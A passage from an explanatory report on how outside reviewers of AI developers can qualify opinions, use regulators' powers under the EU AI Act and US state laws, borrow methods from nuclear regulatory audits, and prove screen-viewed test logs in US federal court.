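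The reviewer should also write a one-sentence summary, because journalists are unlikely to quote the full statement and the developer's press office will otherwise write its own summary. The reviewer's sentence could read: "The reviewer saw a passing score for an earlier version of the model but could not determine whether the company followed its framework."

The developer might fairly object that this makes it look guilty when it may have done nothing wrong, but it can fix that by producing the list of runs and the test of version 4.2.3. It would also be a mistake to hedge every finding equally, because readers couldn't tell the strong findings from the weak ones. If the reviewer reran ten tasks and got matching results, the reviewer should state that in the report without qualification.

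### When auditors qualify or withhold an opinion

Financial auditors have standard ways to report that they couldn't see everything. ISA 705 sets the international rules, and the PCAOB's AS 3105 sets the rules for companies listed in the United States. Under both, the auditor's opinion depends on what went wrong and how far the effects reach. A problem is *material* if it could change a reader's decisions. Under ISA 705, it is also *pervasive* if its effects spread through the accounts or are fundamental to understanding them.

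| | Material, but confined to one part | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| **The accounts are wrong** | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| **The auditor couldn't get enough evidence** | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts "except for" a stated matter. In an adverse opinion, the auditor rejects them, and in a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion.

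Suppose an AI developer made 40 releases last year and couldn't find the approval record for one minor update. The reviewer could reasonably give a qualified opinion that the developer followed its approval rule, except for the possible effects of the missing record. If the developer refuses to list its test runs, the reviewer should issue a disclaimer of opinion, because the gap affects every score in the review. Any of them could be the best of several attempts. If the reviewer finds that the developer regularly released versions it hadn't tested, the opinion should be adverse, because the reviewer has evidence of a breach and isn't just missing evidence of compliance.

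The source of the gap also matters. Under AS 3105, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim when the client significantly restricts the audit. ISA 705 requires the auditor to first ask management to lift such a restriction, then tell the board and look for other evidence. If this fails and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor should resign where that's practical and legal, and otherwise disclaim. Under ISA 210, auditors generally shouldn't accept a job if they can see beforehand that a restriction will force them to disclaim.

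A ban on copies doesn't automatically count as such a restriction. The PCAOB's standard on audit records, AS 1215, requires auditors to identify the documents they inspected. For significant contracts, it calls for copies or abstracts, so a written extract can be enough even there. The notes must let an experienced auditor who had no part in the work understand what the team did, what evidence it found and what it concluded. A reviewer can't meet that standard without taking notes, but one who can write down file names, versions, times and scores could come close without keeping any of the developer's files.

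One auditing rule is a reason for caution about grading each statement separately. Auditors who disclaim an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not add favourable opinions on individual items, because readers might rely on those and overlook the disclaimer. Under AS 3105, auditors who disclaim because of a restriction on their work should not even list the procedures they carried out. AI reviewers shouldn't go that far, since outsiders know so little about these companies that the details are useful. But a report with nine good grades and one "not available" looks like a pass even if the missing item is the one that matters, so the overall conclusion should come first, in the same size of type as everything else.

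### What the European Commission can demand

A regulator with legal powers can request a missing item. In the European Union, the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Article 91, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, lets the Commission ask a developer for the technical documents the Act requires, or for "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. This power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*.

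If a developer has legal duties to test its model, the AI Office could request every log of the hacking test and a list of all the runs. Developers face fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information (Orrick, 2024). A developer that shows a private reviewer one log out of four may have broken no law, but one that sends the AI Office one log after a request for all four risks a fine for incomplete information. The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

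Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model when the documents and information gathered under Article 91 are insufficient to judge compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model) or by other technical means, including source code. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the possible fines.

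The two powers provide different information. An evaluation in November could show that version 4.2.3 solves 24 of the 50 tasks, which would be alarming, but the AI Office would still need the developer's records to find out how many times the developer ran the test in March or who approved the release.

The technical documentation must also include the amount of computing used in training. The Commission can therefore obtain the developer's own figure and punish a false one, but it would still have to check that figure against outside records.

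Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and delete it once they no longer need it. This weakens the argument that a developer can't safely give anyone copies, because officials have a legal duty of confidentiality instead of a contractual one. Because the data must be deleted, the Commission won't serve as a permanent archive. The Act partly fills this gap for developers based outside the EU by requiring their EU representative to keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. Some open-source models are exempt from this requirement.

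The Commission doesn't appear to have announced any use of either power by late 2026. This is weak evidence that it hasn't been active, because the powers were only a few months old and both articles allow the AI Office to start with a "structured dialogue" with the developer, which could easily take place in private.

A private reviewer can make these powers more useful by telling the AI Office about evidence it may not know exists, such as a second log whose file name and date the reviewer noted on a call. The agreement with the developer should therefore let the reviewer give its notes to a regulator, even if the regulator hasn't asked for them.

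### State laws on audits and records

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and report how far outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't require an outside audit or give reviewers a right to see anything. The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with the framework, except for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer could break this rule by quoting in a press release a review that claims more than its evidence supports, particularly if the developer knows what the reviewer didn't see.

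SB 53 is more helpful on records because it requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years. The developer must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. But the retention rule covers only information cut from documents the developer had to publish. The raw log of the hacking test may never have been part of such a document, so a reviewer still needs a retention clause for it.

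New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had a stronger record-keeping rule, which would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, and to keep the records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The state has since amended the Act, moving it closer to California's law, so the 2025 wording is not a reliable guide to what a developer must keep. That wording is still a good model for a contract, because records that let someone repeat a test are more useful than a log they can only read.

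Illinois's SB 315 is the law that makes annual audits compulsory, starting in 2028. A compulsory audit isn't necessarily deeper than a voluntary one, since an auditor who sees the hacking log on a screen for ten minutes has the same evidence either way. But the law can change the consequences of refusing to provide evidence. If auditors decline to give an opinion when a developer won't list its test runs, the developer has to explain to the state why its compulsory audit contains no opinion. The annual audit will add little if auditors quietly accept a written statement instead of the list.

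### How nuclear regulators use records they don't keep

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has worked out in detail how officials can use documents they see only on a screen. Its staff decide whether power companies may build, run or modify reactors. Much of the supporting material, such as detailed calculations, stays with the companies, and the staff inspect it in a "regulatory audit".

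The NRC's *Regulatory Audits* (2019), an instruction to staff, sets out the procedure. Staff may visit the company or read its records on an online portal, often called an electronic reading room. The company has to set up the portal so that staff can't download, copy or store anything. The NRC wants this restriction because a document in its possession may become an official record, which it would have to preserve and which the public could request under freedom of information law.

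However, anything the staff rely on for a regulatory finding should go on the docket, the official file of the case. An audit therefore works in stages:

1. The staff send the company an audit plan, normally at least 14 days ahead, listing the documents and topics they want to cover.
2. They read the records on the portal or on site and question the company's experts.
3. They identify which information the decision will depend on, and the company formally submits it, usually in answer to a written request.
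4. Within 90 days, or before the decision if that's sooner, they write a summary of the audit. It lists the documents they saw in enough detail for someone to retrieve them from the company's files, for example by title, date and revision number.

The summary may contain observations but no final findings, because the staff can't base a licensing decision solely on an audit. It should name the company employees who took part in substantive discussions and describe any departures from the audit plan. The NRC (2026) still uses the method, and in April 2026 it released a plan for auditing a technical report by the fuel supplier GNF.

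When a company formally submits a document to the NRC, it takes legal responsibility for the contents, because NRC regulations require the information that companies provide to be complete and accurate in all material respects. Submission also lets the people affected by a decision see what the decision is based on, or at least that a redacted document exists.

An AI reviewer could also separate what it reads from what it relies on. For example, the reviewer looks through 1,000 tickets on a shared screen, finds that its conclusion depends on six pages, and asks for redacted copies of those six. This is a much smaller request than asking for copies of everything, and a developer would struggle to argue that it can safely show a page to an outsider but can't give anyone a redacted copy. If the developer still refuses, the reviewer reports what it saw on screen and makes no finding that depends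 on those pages.

The NRC has more leverage than reviewers in a voluntary AI review, because it can refuse a licence to a power company that withholds a calculation, while an AI developer doesn't need its reviewers' permission to proceed. Even the NRC's method does little to uncover records that its staff don't know exist.

### Proving in court what was on the screen

Now suppose the log on the screen on 12 June showed a score of 22, above the threshold, and the developer released the model anyway. The company that suffered the cyberattack sues in a US federal court and wants the reviewer to testify about that score. The judge decides whether the jury may hear the evidence (its *admissibility*), and if so, the jury decides how much to believe it (its *weight*).

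Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering a document needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the document is what the party claims. If the reviewer kept a screenshot, testimony that the employee logged in to the developer's system and opened the file would probably be enough. Rule 902 lets a party authenticate some documents without a live witness. For example, a qualified person can certify a company's business records, or certify that a copied file matches the original, typically by comparing hashes. The reviewer can't normally certify the developer's records, but a hash that the developer supplied in March could help a qualified person do so.

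Authenticating a record does not show that its contents are true. When a party certifies a computer system's output under Rule 902(13), the other side can still object that the output is unreliable (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

#### The original-document rule

The reviewer without a screenshot has a bigger problem, because Rule 1002 requires the original to prove a document's contents. The reviewer therefore generally can't tell the jury that the log showed 22. For electronic records, any printout or other readable output counts as an original if it accurately reflects the data. The display on the shared screen may well have been an original, but the reviewer couldn't keep it.

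The rule doesn't stop the reviewer from describing other things, such as who was on the call. It also generally doesn't cover testimony that someone searched a set of records and found no mention of a subject. A reviewer who went through the full index and found no approval ticket for the release could say so.

Normally the company suing would demand the log from the developer before the trial. If the log still shows 22, nobody needs the reviewer's memory. Rule 1004 deals with the cases in which this fails. It allows other evidence of the contents, including testimony, in any of these situations:

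- The originals are lost or destroyed, and the party offering the evidence didn't cause this in bad faith.
- No court procedure can obtain the original.
- The opposing party had the original, knew that it would be needed at the trial or hearing, and didn't produce it.
- The document isn't closely related to a main issue in the case.

If the developer deleted the log, the reviewer who saw it once may become an important witness. The developer can't have that testimony excluded on the ground that the original is missing. It could instead produce a log with the number 17 in it and claim that this is the one the reviewer saw. Under Rule 1008, the jury generally decides disputes over whether a document produced at trial is the original, or whether someone's account of the original's contents is accurate.

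Rule 1007 also lets a party prove a document's contents through the other side's own testimony or written statement, so written representations are very useful against the developer even though they are weak evidence in its favour. If the developer had told the reviewer in a signed letter that the score was 22, the company suing could use the letter without having to explain why it didn't produce the log.

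#### Business records and hearsay

Hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it says is true, is usually inadmissible. Whether a developer's log is hearsay can depend on which side offers it. When a company suing the developer offers a record that the developer's employees wrote as part of their jobs, the record counts as the opposing party's own statement, which isn't hearsay. Many courts also hold that a log generated entirely by a machine isn't hearsay, because no person made the statement.

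The developer can't use the first of these routes for its own records. If it wants to show the jury a release checklist, it will usually rely on Rule 803(6), the exception for business records. Someone with knowledge of the event must have made the record, or supplied its information, at about the time of the event. The developer must have kept the record in the course of regular business and made such records as a regular practice. A custodian or another qualified witness must establish all this, in person or by certificate. The other side can still keep the record out by showing that its source or the way it was prepared makes it untrustworthy.

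A reviewer who saw only one checklist, on a call in June, is a poor witness for this purpose, because the witness needs to know how the company makes and keeps its checklists. The business-records exception is also a bad fit for a summary that staff prepared for the review. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's accident report as an ordinary business record, because the railway's business was running trains and the report's main use was in litigation.

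The reviewer's own notes are also hearsay, but Rule 803(5) allows them to be read aloud if the reviewer no longer remembers the call well enough to testify fully. The reviewer must have made the notes while the memory was fresh, and they must reflect it accurately. The jury doesn't get the notes as an exhibit unless the other side offers them. A developer that bans notes therefore also limits what a court could later learn.

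#### Expert opinions

The reviewer might testify as an expert instead, giving an opinion on whether the developer ran the hacking test properly. Rule 703 lets experts base opinions on facts they have seen or learned about, even inadmissible ones, if experts in the field would reasonably rely on that kind of information. The developer's lawyers would ask whether any competent evaluator relies on a log seen once on somebody else's screen. They could quote auditing standards, which rank such evidence low. The reviewer would have a stronger case after choosing the run, comparing it with two other systems and rerunning some of the tasks.

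Rule 703 doesn't make an inadmissible log admissible. The side that called the expert can reveal such a log's contents to the jury only if their value in explaining the expert's opinion substantially outweighs the risk of prejudice.

In criminal cases, the Supreme Court's decision in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) also restricts experts from passing on another analyst's statements to the jury when the defendant can't question that analyst. Furman reports that courts disagree about whether experts may even rely on such statements, and that most seem to have decided they may not. If one reviewer watches the screen for the prosecution and a colleague testifies, the defence will probably object, so the reviewer who saw the log should testify.

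#### What a jury would make of it

Persuading the jury may be harder than getting the testimony admitted. Few jurors will be impressed by a reviewer who looked at a log for two minutes, eight months before the trial, and didn't write down the version. They will find it much harder to dismiss one who has dated notes with the file name, all 50 results and the developer's corrections from the end of the call. If the developer destroyed the log after it had a duty to preserve it for the lawsuit, the judge can penalise the developer. However, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the log was unfavourable only after a finding that the developer meant to deprive the other side of it.

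These rules apply to federal courts. State courts have their own rules, which are often similar. Government agencies usually accept a wider range of evidence in their hearings, so they may be able to hear testimony that a court would exclude, but they still have to decide how much to believe it.

### Proposed rules for AI evidence

The federal courts have considered new rules for evidence that AI has produced or faked. Proposed Rule 707 would cover the output of an AI system when a party offers it without an expert. Suppose an AI model reads 1,300 transcripts and reports that 90% of the agents joined an attack. Before a jury could see that report, it would have to meet the same reliability tests as a human expert's testimony. The May 2026 draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system works. According to Furman, its accompanying note tells judges to consider which records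 the system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce the result, which are also good questions for a reviewer who delegates reading to AI.

The proposal has stalled. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the advisory committee published it for comment in August 2025 but declined to advance it on 7 May 2026, and the committee above it sent it back for further study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. On 15 October the committee heard from experts who struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*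 (2026). For now, an expert who uses AI must satisfy the existing Rule 702, and judges have no special rule for AI output offered without an expert.

The committee is also keeping in reserve a working draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c). A party who calls a video fake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The side offering the video would then have to show that it's more likely than not genuine, a higher standard than Rule 901 normally sets. Baker Botts notes that representatives of OpenAI and Meta told the October meeting that fakes are becoming harder to detect, but that only 15 of the 931 judges who answered a survey had reported a deepfake challenge.

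The draft would make some recorded video walkthroughs harder to authenticate. Today, a reviewer who watched on a call as an employee carried a phone past 128 racks could probably authenticate the recording by testifying that it shows what appeared on the call. Under the draft, that testimony would not ordinarily be enough once the other side had produced evidence of fakery, because, as Furman's committee observes, a witness with knowledge may sincerely believe a deepfake is genuine. The reviewer would then need support from outside the video, such as the manufacturer's list of serial numbers.
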